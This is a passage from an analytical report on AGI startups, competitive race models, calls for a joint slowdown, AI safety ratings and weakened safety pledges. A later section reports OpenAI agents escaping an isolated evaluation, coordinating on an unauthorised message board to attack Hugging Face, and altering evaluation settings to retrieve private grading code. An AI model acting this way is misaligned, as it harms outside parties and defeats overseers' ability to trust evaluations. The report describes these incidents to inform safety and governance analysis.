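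| Labs racing | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 81% |

Gan assumed the 75% figure for three labs, borrowing it from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so only the differences between the rows are informative. Gan kept total danger fixed for any given research share, so the increase comes entirely from labs hurrying. When each additional lab brings its own danger, labs may slow down as the field grows, but total risk still rises from one lab to five in every case Gan ran.

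All the labs in this model have the same computing power, so adding a fourth is more like Meta catching up with the leaders than like SSI starting up. A company with about 50 people and a small fraction of OpenAI's chips would have a much smaller effect until it reached a similar scale.

### Resources, prizes and shared safety research

Capability is fixed in the original model, but real companies can buy more of it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is spread across more firms, a larger share goes to speed. If there are enough firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm would suffer from a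 catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

A new startup partly fits this picture. Its senior researchers usually come from an existing lab, and the supply of the best chips is limited in the short run, so it uses talent and chips that other labs would otherwise have. But its investors may bring money that would not otherwise have gone into AI. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. With few firms, some of the extra resources go into safety and can reduce the risk.

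Companies also earn money before the race ends. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race with many rounds, with a small prize for the fastest participant in each and a much larger one at the finish. Participants who ignore safety procedures move faster and avoid the cost of following them. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the small prizes every time they release a model. SSI has given up those prizes, so it has fewer occasions to skip safety procedures but relies more on the final prize.

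Governments could make that final prize less tempting. The economists Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri modelled a contest to build AGI and, according to Emery and colleagues, showed that public procurement and taxes on AI development can encourage cooperation and reduce risk. A tax that applied equally to everyone would also make founding another lab less attractive.

Competition does not always affect safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes a market in which other firms pay to use an AI company's model. When a rival provider enters or threatens to, fees fall but investment in safety stays the same. Unlike in a race, no provider in this market gets ahead by being less safe. The result is a reasonable guide to a startup such as Thinking Machines, which sells a service for adapting mid-range models, but a poor guide to a company trying to reach superintelligence first.

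The original model also omits safety research that helps everyone. If a startup found a cheap way to stop models from deceiving their users and published it, its rivals could become safer too. Some of the benefit might be lost, though, if developers respond to better safety methods by building more powerful models sooner, much as a driver with better brakes might drive faster. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* lets users explore whether a shared safety breakthrough leads to safer systems.

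Gan's model gives a rough estimate of this effect. Making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs kept the same research share. But the labs respond by speeding up, so the chance falls only to 66%, and about a quarter of the gain is lost. Rivals can also benefit only from research they can see. SSI had published no paper by late November 2026, so its work has not yet made anyone else's models safer.

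In theory, sharing findings about capabilities could reduce the risk more. In Gan's model, if every lab publishes these findings immediately, no lab can get ahead, and all slow to the pace that would be best for them jointly. Actual releases fall well short of this. Reflection AI and Thinking Machines publish model weights, but labs can keep their latest research private, and foreign rivals can use whatever labs publish.

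### Can a careful entrant improve the field?

The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and SSI all argued in some form that a lab with better motives would make a good outcome more likely. Critics reply that each of these labs adds another competitor. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, describes Anthropic as committed to "racing to superintelligence", whatever its leaders say about the risks.

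A careful lab can make the race safer by winning it. Suppose three labs have an average safety level of 25%, and a fourth lowers theirs to 20%, as in the earlier table. If the fourth lab is 90% safe, it needs about a 7% chance of winning for the race to be safer overall. Under the original model's rules, however, a team that insisted on 90% safety would win fewer than one race in 1,000, because precautions would slow it down so much. The case for a careful entrant is stronger if precautions slow it only a little or if its method is much better than everyone else's.

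In that model, an entrant that could prove it would never cut corners on safety would do little harm, because rivals would know it was too slow to threaten them. The danger comes from an entrant that might abandon its principles when it gets close to AGI. SSI's founders say that safety will always stay ahead of capabilities, but nobody outside the company can enforce that promise. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all weakened their pledges to pause unilaterally, which gives rivals less reason to believe a new lab's promises.

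A careful lab can also help by changing how others behave. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, if one firm convincingly commits to moving cautiously, its rivals slow down too. They also find that a cautious public project can help in some circumstances. A government project could more plausibly play this role than a startup because it does not need to impress investors.

Gan estimates that this effect is modest. If one of three labs almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50% of computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. A rule that held all three labs to the same low level would reduce that chance to 6%. These figures also apply to an existing competitor that slows down, which removes some pressure from the race, whereas a careful newcomer has to make up for the pressure it adds.

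The reasons people found new labs can also make the race more dangerous. In the original model, the leader must be less careful when the team behind it has more enmity towards it, meaning that team would be more unhappy to see it win. With a lead of 0.2, the leader could maintain a safety level of 0.4 if the second team's enmity were 0.5, but only 0.2 if it were 1. Founders who leave a lab because they think it is reckless are likely to regard its success as a bad outcome, so their new lab can push the leader to take less care even if the new lab is careful itself.

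There is some historical evidence for both sides. OpenAI began as a non-profit that wanted to put humanity's interests first, but its launch of ChatGPT spurred Google to announce a rival chatbot. Anthropic, however, received the highest overall grade of nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), though it was only a C+. Nobody can know whether Anthropic's researchers would have made OpenAI more careful or faster if Anthropic had never existed.

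The argument that a careful entrant makes the race safer is weakest for a company that races in secret, publishes no safety research and can't prove it will keep its promises. It would be stronger for a startup that published its safety methods and let outsiders check how capable its systems were. Such a company could improve other labs' practices even if it never reached the frontier.

### The calls for a joint slowdown

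In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that these offers were heavily conditional. Well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time under identical terms that others could verify. No company offered to pause first. The proposals also did not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would judge.

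Pressure from employees grew in July, when more than 1,000 staff at AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao, a signatory from OpenAI, who wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for pacing in a September essay. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei followed it with a second essay listing five things AI legislation should include.

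The US government has chosen a different approach, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It has no penalties and sets no limit on the speed of AI development. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Gan calculates that if audits led every lab to spend five times as much of its computing power on safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, and that it would fall further if the labs did not race faster in response.

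OpenAI's proposal of 30 November for agreed limits goes further. It would restrict how capable superintelligence can be relative to people, and the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. According to Constantin, the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models are doing. The proposal does not specify that limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

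OpenAI suggests measuring progress with perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's uncertainty about the next token is, on average, the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens, so a lower score is better. Perplexity would allow fair comparisons among companies that train language models, if they all used the same text. It would work badly for AMI Labs, whose world models predict how physical surroundings will change, or for Ineffable Intelligence, which wants its systems to learn by trial and error. Either company could build a very capable system that predicts text poorly, so a limit based on perplexity would miss some of the startups that differ most from the incumbents.

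OpenAI also says that when an AI agent broke out of a test environment in September, the company temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, "at a real competitive cost". A lab can therefore pause on its own for a while, but the competitive disadvantage helps to explain why OpenAI wants its rivals to follow the same rules.

### Could an unseen startup undo a deal?

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), shows that the level of danger determines whether the race is the prisoner's dilemma that people often describe. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing whatever its rivals do, so no voluntary deal could last. In the paper's model, two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a steady rate. If a firm moves ahead of what safety research can handle, it puts both firms at risk of a disaster that would end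 their profits. When that risk is low, the firms always race. When it is high, they hold back out of self-interest. In between, each firm will hold back if it expects the other to, so a deal depends on trust.

Secrecy makes it harder for firms to trust each other. Fudenberg and Koh studied what happens if each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay. A firm that breaks the agreement can then build a lead before its rival responds. For example, if safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, a firm that races in secret for a year gains a lead worth six months of racing.

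Their equations show how long a delay can be before a deal fails. The table is based on invented figures, in which safety research moves at half the firms' top speed and firms discount future profits by 25% a year. A year's progress at top speed is assumed to raise a firm's own profits by about 49% and cut its rival's by about 18%. For simplicity, the risk is also assumed to be the same however far a firm goes beyond what safety research can handle.

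| Yearly rate of disaster once a firm goes too far | Longest delay at which both firms still hold back |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | No delay is short enough |
| 11% | About 8 months |
| 15% | About 4 years |
| 20% or more | Any delay |

SSI has gone more than two years without showing a model. If an equally strong rival were that secretive, the agreement would fail if companies believed a breach carried a yearly risk of 11%, but hold if they believed the risk was 15%. The exact numbers mean little, but an agreement can withstand more secrecy when companies believe a breach would be more dangerous.

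A startup far behind the incumbents would have to catch up before it could break a limit on the most capable systems. How soon it could do so depends on how much the deal slows the incumbents. Suppose the startup is three years behind and progresses at the incumbents' normal speed. If they don't slow down, it never catches them. If they halve their speed, it catches them in six years, and if they stop completely, it takes three. A one-year pause would therefore carry little risk from such a startup, but a pause of several years would need to include it. SSI could catch up much sooner if its undisclosed method works.

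Incumbents might abandon a deal before a startup had overtaken them. A convincing rumour that SSI was close to superintelligence would give OpenAI the same reason to resume whether or not it was true. False alarms are likely, since two rumoured launches of an SSI model in 2026 did not happen.

The conditions on the calls for a pause don't make clear whether startups have to take part. SSI has raised about $8 billion, which is a lot for a company its size but little compared with OpenAI. If "well-resourced" excludes SSI, it could keep going while the others stopped. If it includes SSI, a refusal from that one 50-person company could block the whole agreement. A threshold based on computing power would be clearer than one based on money, because it could bring in a startup once its training runs were large enough to matter.

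Outside evaluators could solve part of the trust problem. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that a group such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, could work inside a company and report on its progress before release. This would shorten the delay that makes cheating attractive. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has announced it will allow some form of these "embedded evaluators". If an evaluator stated that SSI was well below an agreed limit, the incumbents would also be less likely to panic.

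Chip suppliers could make it harder for AI companies to refuse evaluators. SSI and Thinking Machines both depend on Nvidia for their next large computers, and Nvidia could require customers above a certain size to accept evaluators. But Nvidia also owns part of both companies and makes money when they expand, so governments would probably have to force it to impose that requirement.

Such rules could also protect incumbents from competition, as critics of government intervention have warned. A deal that froze everyone at their current level would preserve the leaders' advantage. A common ceiling would be fairer because a startup could keep improving until it reached it. Agreements between competitors can also raise antitrust concerns, and Gan argues that regulators should treat limits on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices.

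The lack of US-China cooperation is currently a bigger obstacle to a deal than startups are. The incumbents' conditions require China to take part, and The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that the US president has ruled out such cooperation. Chinese developers such as Moonshot are also much closer to the frontier than SSI is known to be. If the two governments reached an agreement, startups would matter more, particularly if the agreement lasted several years.

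## Do AGI startups disclose less and take less care?

AGI startups disclose much less about safety than incumbents do. Whether they also take less care is unknown, partly because the main safety ratings leave out SSI, Thinking Machines and the other four startups in FutureSearch's forecasts. In those ratings, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do better than most challengers, but independent companies don't do consistently better or worse than those owned by a large technology firm.

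### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute has published its AI Safety Index since November 2024. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and gave that evidence to seven outside experts. They included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Robert Trager, a co-author of the research on technology races by Emery-Xu and colleagues.

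The evidence covers 37 indicators in six areas.

| Area | Indicators | What the experts looked at |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests of current models for dangerous abilities, including tests by outsiders |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, known incidents and military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How well the published framework identifies and controls risks |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people |
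| Governance and accountability | 4 | Company structure and protection for whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Openness about models and incidents, voluntary commitments and lobbying |

Each expert graded the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six areas. On its scale, an A is 4.0, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0.

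| Company | Score | Grade | Group | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Incumbent | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Incumbent | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Incumbent | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Challenger | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | Challenger | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | Challenger | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | Challenger | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | Challenger | No |
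| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Challenger | No |

The institute gives OpenAI a C in its scorecard but a C+ in its discussion of the results. The C matches OpenAI's score of 2.28, since a C+ starts at 2.3 on the institute's scale. The scores are more informative than the letter grades, because OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C when its score dropped by 0.03 from 2.31 in the Winter 2025 edition.

No company got more than a D+ for existential safety. None had run human uplift trials on the models in the Index. In these trials, researchers compare how well people do a dangerous task, such as planning the production of a toxin, with and without the model's help. Almost no company had arranged a truly independent review of its safety evaluations.

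### Two ways to group the scores

The six independent companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) average 1.21. The three that belong to large technology firms (Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud) average 1.40. Independent companies look slightly less careful by this comparison.

The three incumbents, the companies with the most widely used frontier models, average 2.32, about three times the six challengers' average of 0.75. The table combines the two groupings.

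| | Part of a large technology firm | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbents | 2.01 (Google DeepMind) | 2.47 (Anthropic and OpenAI) |
| Challengers | 1.10 (Meta and Alibaba Cloud) | 0.58 (Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) |
| All | 1.40 | 1.21 |

Independent incumbents score higher than Google DeepMind, but independent challengers score lower than Meta and Alibaba, so independence alone does little to predict a company's score.

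The gap between independent companies and the others is also small enough to be a coincidence. Of the 84 ways to pick three companies out of nine, 60 produce a gap at least as large in either direction. Picking the three incumbents produces the largest gap.

The ownership comparison also depends on how analysts classify xAI. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* lists it as "SpaceXAI (formerly xAI)", which suggests it is now part of Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Moving xAI out of the independent group reverses the order, with independent companies averaging 1.32 and the rest 1.21.

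The order was also different six months earlier, when the independent companies averaged 1.66 and the others 1.39 in the Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 scores. Since then, the scores of xAI and DeepSeek have fallen by about half, and the institute has added Mistral. The incumbents led in both editions, averaging 2.35 in winter against 1.08 for all the other companies.

A sample of nine companies is too small to show why the incumbents lead. The incumbents have more money, larger staffs and stronger models than most of the others. All three incumbents also answered the institute's 35-question survey. The five companies that answered it have the five highest scores, averaging 1.83 against 0.58 for the four that didn't. Answering earns some credit directly, because taking part is one of the 37 indicators. It also lets a company describe practices that outsiders couldn't otherwise see.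 But companies with good practices may also be more willing to answer.

The grades for current harms rely more on benchmark results and public incidents than on what companies say about themselves. Converted back to numbers, the incumbents' letter grades average about 2.2 and the challengers' about 0.8. That gap is nearly as large as the overall one, so the incumbents' overall lead probably doesn't come only from better paperwork.

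It still doesn't follow that becoming an incumbent makes a company more careful. Incumbents can afford more safety work, and some of their customers may demand it, but careful companies may also be more likely to succeed. All three incumbents already had widely used models when the Index began, so the Index can't show whether they were more careful than today's startups at the same age.

### A comparison within China

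Comparing two companies in the same country removes some of these differences. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, is an independent AI developer, and Alibaba Cloud is the computing arm of a large e-commerce group. They scored 0.88 and 0.87, and received the same grade in five of the six areas. In the sixth, governance, Alibaba got a D- and Z.ai an F.

Neither company has published a safety framework. The Future of Life Institute says both ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than independent leadership on safety, and criticises the companies for leaving the government to handle highly advanced AI entirely. If that is right, national rules may matter more than whether a company is a startup or an established firm.

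DeepSeek makes that explanation less convincing, because it scored only 0.47 despite working under the same national rules and receiving the same criticism. The three companies' scores had been much closer in winter, between 0.98 and 1.12. The institute also keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the experts agreed about Z.ai and Alibaba or whether large disagreements cancelled out.

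Z.ai is also an imperfect stand-in for an AGI startup because, although it is independent, it has public models that outsiders can test. Its match with Alibaba suggests that a small developer can be about as careful as a much larger one, but it is weak evidence about a company like SSI that has released nothing.

### Why the startups have no grades

The institute mainly selects companies that have deployed the most capable models, or that once did and are still investing in new ones. For the summer edition, it used rankings from 11 April 2026 on Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. It also includes at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia.

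DeepSeek had no model in the top ten when the institute made its selection. The institute kept DeepSeek in the Index for one more edition because of the company's sustained investment in research towards superintelligence. SSI has also invested heavily in superintelligence, but it isn't in the Index because it has never deployed a model.

This rule makes sense for an index of the most powerful public models, but it rewards silence. Mistral's last place was one of the institute's headline findings. Even if SSI had worse safety practices than Mistral, it would have received no bad publicity from the Index. Readers could easily mistake SSI's absence from the list of failing companies for a good sign.

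Thinking Machines and Reflection AI released their first models after the selection date. They may not appear in the next edition either, because their models are still well below the frontier.

The institute could grade much of what a lab does before it releases anything. The indicators on risk assessment and current harms, plus two on technical documentation, mostly require a public model. Those make up 17 of the 37, and the other 20 are mainly about the company. The institute could ask SSI who has the power to stop a training run, how it monitors models that only its staff use, and how employees can report a danger. It could also fairly ask for a plan to control superintelligence, since a safe superintelligence is supposed to be SSI's only product.

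Two other ratings also give no score to a startup that has released no model and published no safety framework. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) left out developers that had not released a foundation model that year. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored only companies that had published a safety framework.

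### Do the other ratings agree?

Stelling and her colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, scored twelve safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company states the greatest risk it is willing to accept. A company could meet it by naming the number of deaths or the amount of economic damage it would consider intolerable.

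Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Google DeepMind 20%. These three incumbents are again ahead as a group, averaging 29% compared with 16% for the other nine companies. Meta scored 21%, just above Google DeepMind, partly because its framework describes possible disasters and their causes in more detail.

Ownership again makes little difference. The five clearly independent companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Magic and Cohere) average 20%, and the six large technology firms average 17%. These averages exclude G42, an Abu Dhabi company that scored 24% and whose framework SaferAI helped to write. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the current scores may differ.

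A startup can publish a safety framework long before it becomes an incumbent. Magic, a startup that builds AI for writing software, has published an "AGI Readiness Policy" although it is not one of the leading developers. The policy scored only 11%, but it scored higher than the frameworks of Naver, a large South Korean internet company, and Cohere, an established AI developer.

The scores measure what companies promise in writing. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company with strong internal practices but little documentation could score worse than one with detailed promises that it breaks. xAI, for example, committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card.

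The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers a wider range of information, including training data, energy use and who uses a model. For the latest edition, from December 2025, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was 41, down from 58 the year before, though stricter indicators may explain part of the drop.

The three most transparent companies were IBM, with a record score of 95, and two much younger companies, Writer and AI21 Labs. The three averaged 78, and all sell mainly to other businesses. The incumbents were in a middle group that averaged 36. A company's transparency therefore seems to depend more on its customers than on its age or size.

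| Company | AI Safety Index, 2026 | SaferAI score, 2025 | Transparency Index, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | Middle group |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | Middle group |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% | Middle group |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | Middle group |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | No framework to score | Did not respond |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | No framework to score | 26 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | 14 |
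| DeepSeek | 0.47 | No framework to score | 32 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | No framework to score | Bottom group |
| The six AGI startups | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated |

xAI and Mistral do badly on both indexes, and the incumbents do better than either company. The results for DeepSeek and Alibaba differ between the indexes, and the incumbents do much worse on transparency than on safety. One reason for these differences is that a company can score well on transparency by reporting its water use or data sources, which is of little help to a safety analyst assessing dangerous capabilities.

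Participation matters in the Transparency Index too, where companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) says that only 30% of the companies its team contacted agreed to prepare one, down from 74% the year before. Anthropic did not, so the researchers assembled its information themselves.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that a company's transparency depends mainly on how much it chooses to prioritise it. AI21 Labs' transparency score supports this view, since it rose from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025 even though the researchers had made some requirements stricter. An AGI startup that wanted to be open could probably make a similar improvement.

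### What the six startups have made public

There is little public evidence of the things an outsider would hope to find from each startup: a safety framework, a system card for any model, tests by independent experts, a named safety team and published safety research. That doesn't show that the companies do no safety work. The 2020 survey of AGI projects also found too little information to determine how more than half of its 72 projects approached safety.

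METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published frameworks, and none of the six startups is among them. This is weak evidence about late 2026 because the list is out of date. It includes a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February. Discovery Loop did not exist then, and AMI Labs and Ineffable were only a few months old.

**Safe Superintelligence** (SSI) is the clearest case of non-disclosure. 机器之心 reported in August 2026 that SSI had published no research and that its website had long contained little more than a mission statement and a link for job applicants. There is no public sign of a safety framework or outside safety tests. SSI has no public model that would need a system card.

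SSI's founders say they work on safety and capabilities together, so they may see no need for a separate safety team. That could be a good way to organise a company of about 50 people. It also means outsiders can't tell how many of them spend most of their time on safety.

SSI is not unusually late with a framework. According to METR, Anthropic was the first company to try such a policy, in September 2023, when it was more than two and a half years old, about the age SSI is now. But SSI has a dozen published examples to copy, which Anthropic did not have. Anthropic had also published research on aligning language models by the end of its first year.

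A framework would be most useful before SSI starts training much larger models. According to Dina, SSI expects its computing power to increase tenfold within 12 months of Nvidia's investment. SSI could publish which dangerous abilities it will test for and who can stop a training run, without revealing anything about its method.

**Thinking Machines** is easier to examine because independent researchers can run safety tests on its open models without the company's permission. Developers usually release open weights with a short model card that covers details such as the model's size and licence. It is unclear whether Thinking Machines has published anything closer to a full system card, which would include results from tests for dangerous capabilities.

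The company has made some contribution to safety research. At launch, it promised to share code, data and model specifications with outside alignment researchers. John Schulman, one of its co-founders, worked with Anthropic researchers on *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025). They gave models requests in which two values conflicted, and used differences in the models' answers to find gaps and contradictions in developers' written rules. The company has no public safety framework and no known dedicated safety team.

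Customers who use Thinking Machines' main product, Tinker, to adapt a model can also remove its safeguards, for example by training it on thousands of harmful requests paired with helpful answers. The AI Safety Index includes an indicator on whether companies prevent this. An account of how Thinking Machines screens customers and their training data would be more useful than a general statement about its values.

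**Reflection AI** also publishes model weights, so outsiders can test its Beam model. But it can't withdraw the model if they find a serious problem. There is no public evidence that independent experts tested Beam before its release.

Reflection has been more cautious with Laser, its autonomous hacking tool, which it offers only to approved partners. This is one of the few precautions that outsiders can see at any of the six startups. How much it helps depends on how Reflection chooses those partners and whether it monitors what they do. Reflection has the most obvious need of the six for a published safety policy now, because it already has a product that criminals would want.

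**Ineffable Intelligence** has no known safety framework, safety team or published safety research. Even a conventional framework might miss part of the risk from its reward-driven approach. Outsiders would need to know how the company chooses rewards and what it does when a system finds an unintended way to earn them. The company could publish examples of such failures, as OpenAI did with a boat-racing game.

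**AMI Labs** has no known safety publications either. This matters less for now, because AMI is probably the furthest of the six from the frontier. Analysts would also learn little from running the usual tests for help with weapons or hacking on a system that predicts physical surroundings. If AMI's models started to control robots, analysts would want to know how often the models' predictions were dangerously wrong.

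**Discovery Loop** has no framework, which is unsurprising for such a new company. But it already runs AI agents on its own models and infrastructure, and it has not explained publicly how it monitors those agents or what would make it shut them down. The developers of the models it uses may have built in some safeguards, but these can't replace checks inside the company.

Internal use is also a weak point for incumbents. The Future of Life Institute found that only OpenAI disclosed how its external tests related to internal deployment. OpenAI acknowledged that outsiders had finished testing only after "some period of broad internal use". So even at a company that does more external testing than most, employees can be using a powerful model before outsiders have finished testing it.

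### Safety failures at the best-rated companies

OpenAI scored highest for risk assessment in the summer Index, at 2.54. In July 2026, about a month after the institute stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation that was supposed to keep them isolated.

METR investigated the break-in and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored rather than to steal the answers.

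OpenAI also disclosed an intrusion into its own systems, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI #195*. On 19 July, five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's research computers. They changed an evaluation's settings and retrieved private code for grading it.

The break-in shows that serious failures can happen despite risk assessment that is thorough by industry standards. It also shows that a company can harm outsiders without releasing a product, since the agents were taking part in a test. A startup that runs many agents internally could have the same problem.

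If agents at Discovery Loop or SSI interfered with their own tests, the public would probably find out only if the company or an employee disclosed it. Hugging Face had a chance to notice an attack on its own systems, but the events of 19 July took place on OpenAI's computers.

Counting known incidents would therefore be a poor way to compare startups with incumbents. Suppose two labs each have ten serious incidents in a year, and one discloses eight while the other discloses one. The more open lab would look eight times as dangerous. Disclosing incidents can also cost a lab money if it helps someone sue. The Los Angeles Times reported in November that California had sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company's safeguards were inadequate.

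Anthropic, which has the highest overall grade, has also received serious criticism from METR. The company had argued in a risk report that, as of July 2026, misalignment in its models (aims it did not intend) posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, gave a best guess that the risk was low. But METR thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic damage, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

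METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. That is a serious weakness, because the models' limited abilities keep the risk low for now, and those abilities are improving quickly.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. Because of these examples, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. So even a relatively open company can look safer from its published documents than it does to someone with better access.

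These findings reflect badly on Anthropic, but they don't show that it is less careful than SSI. METR could criticise Anthropic's argument because the company had written it down and let outsiders examine some of the evidence. SSI has published no comparable argument, so any judgement about it, favourable or unfavourable, deserves less confidence.

### Precautions that no rating covers

A company can also take a precaution that the three ratings don't record. Moonshot, a Chinese developer that none of them covers, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro to make the model less useful to hackers. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above the previous model's 33%.

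Moonshot gave up some performance for safety, but the new model is still far better at hacking than the old one. The precaution removed only about a sixth of the improvement. Moonshot published the weights in November, so users can try to restore the lost skills with further training.

The before-and-after scores are still more useful than a promise to take cybersecurity seriously, because they show what the precaution achieved and how much danger remained. Reflection AI could report the same comparison for its next open model.

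## What happens to safety commitments when a startup becomes an incumbent?

Startups that became leading AI companies have kept some of their safety promises but weakened several that could have put them behind competitors. DeepMind never won the independence it wanted from Google. OpenAI's non-profit still controls the company, but investors' profits are no longer capped. Anthropic no longer promises to pause development on its own, although it has recently held back new models. Older companies weakened similar promises over the same period, so growth alone doesn't explain the change.

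### DeepMind

DeepMind's founders made safety a condition of selling the company. When Google bought it in January 2014, for a reported £400 million, the founders said Google had agreed to create an ethics board and to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use. The contract is secret. In 2019 the magazine 1843 reported that a separate agreement gave the ethics board ultimate control over any AGI DeepMind built. Google has never publicly named the board's members or described any decision the board made.

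DeepMind's leaders spent years trying to win more independence from Google. According to a 2021 report in the Wall Street Journal, they wanted a legal structure similar to a non-profit's because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring and planned to have a committee, mostly of its own executives, review the ethics of DeepMind's work. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, and the combined group now builds Google's main commercial models.

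In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract, Google promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika justified the change by saying that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. The Future of Life Institute now lists Google DeepMind among the companies that once banned military uses and have since sought defence work.

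The founders could threaten to leave, but they had little other power to enforce the terms of the sale. They no longer owned the company, outsiders couldn't read the contract, and the ethics board had no public role.

### OpenAI

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any other project that shared its values, cared about safety and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger, according to the charter, is a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

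OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in March 2019 because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, more than it could raise in donations. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their money. Anything above that would go to the non-profit, which also controlled the for-profit arm. Microsoft invested $1 billion four months later.

In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman as CEO. Nearly all of the company's employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was reinstated within five days. The board had the legal right to remove him, but in practice it depended on employees who could rebuild the company elsewhere.

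OpenAI also failed to keep a promise it made in July 2023 to give 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control superintelligence. It dissolved the team less than a year later. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The other co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, went on to found SSI.

OpenAI restructured again in October 2025, turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which Anthropic already was. It also removed the cap on investors' returns, arguing that investors supplying such large sums wanted ordinary shares. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26% and kept the power to appoint the company's directors.

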